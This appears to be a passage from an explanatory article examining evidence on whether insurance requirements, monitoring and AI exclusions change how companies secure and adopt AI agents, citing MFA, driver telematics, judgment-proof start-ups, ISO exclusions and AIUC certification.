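### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says MFA became standard because insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s.

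Trout and colleagues give insurers less credit. They think competition for customers kept insurers from requiring multifactor authentication (MFA) early enough to limit the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. Insurers have since agreed on minimum security measures that include MFA.

Companies had other reasons to adopt MFA after the surge. Cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, a company with a $1 million loss would pay $720,000 itself, which gave companies a strong reason to improve their security whatever their insurers demanded. The insurers' requirement probably persuaded some companies that had been putting off MFA. To measure the requirement's effect on losses, researchers would have to compare those companies with similar ones whose insurers did not require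 MFA.

The requirement also had to be enforceable. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may say it uses multifactor authentication but forget to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer covering AI agents could have the same problem if a customer requires human approval for payments but leaves one of its agents exempt.

### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

Car insurance provides clearer evidence that insurers can make people safer. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and monitoring made them 30% safer still. Simply comparing monitored and unmonitored drivers would therefore have overstated the effect of monitoring.

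AI insurers could run a similar study by recording how often the same companies' agents made mistakes before and after monitoring began. They would have to account for improvements in the underlying models, which might have reduced the mistakes anyway.

### What exclusions do to incentives

If insurance makes companies careless, an exclusion might make them more careful. If the landlord whose heating agent let the pipes freeze had to pay for the tenant's ruined stock because of CG 40 47, the landlord would have a good reason to install a backup thermostat.

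That incentive is limited by what a company can afford to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a start-up has $1 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage. A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $50,000 in expected damage. But the start-up can lose only $1 million, so the safeguard would save it just $5,000 a year on average. The start-up therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the accident happened, the victims would receive at most a tenth of what they were owed.

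Insurance could make the safeguard worthwhile for the start-up. If an insurer charged the expected loss for $10 million in cover, installing the safeguard would cut the premium from $100,000 to $50,000. But the start-up probably wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because without insurance its own expected loss is only $10,000. A customer, an investor or the law would have to require it. Trout suggests requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but argues against a broad requirement that covers routine risks.

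Exclusions also give companies like the contractor with the AI-drafted safety plan a reason not to keep records that could help prevent the next accident.

CSIS describes the exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal", because insurers that refuse to cover AI do not set conditions for using it safely. In July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. An insurer that includes one in a company's policy would not give the company a discount for making its agents safer.

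### Whether cover has changed how companies use agents

In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed AI adoption because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. The finding is about errors, so it doesn't show that insurance would have changed their minds.

CSIS predicts that AI exclusions will slow adoption in the United States. So far, companies' spending on AI has risen quickly, and Trout and colleagues estimate that company spending on the most advanced systems grew by over 300% in 2025. But ISO's exclusions did not take effect until January 2026, so most companies could still hope that their existing policies would cover AI. The growth is therefore weak evidence of what they would do without cover.

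AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of potential US economic output over ten years depends on insurers supporting AI adoption. It reached that figure by changing the US score for AI readiness in an International Monetary Fund forecast, not by observing companies that gained or lost insurance.

China may eventually provide a useful comparison. In March 2026, its government issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance that named AI as a priority, according to CSIS. Chinese technology insurance premiums had already grown by about 44% in 2025, but that figure includes other technologies and does not show whether insurance led companies to use more AI.

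ElevenLabs went through AIUC's tests and audit to qualify for its insurance policy, which is more direct evidence that insurance can influence what a company does. The company may also have wanted the certificate to reassure buyers. Its announcement gives no failure rates from before and after certification, so it doesn't show whether the company's agents became safer.
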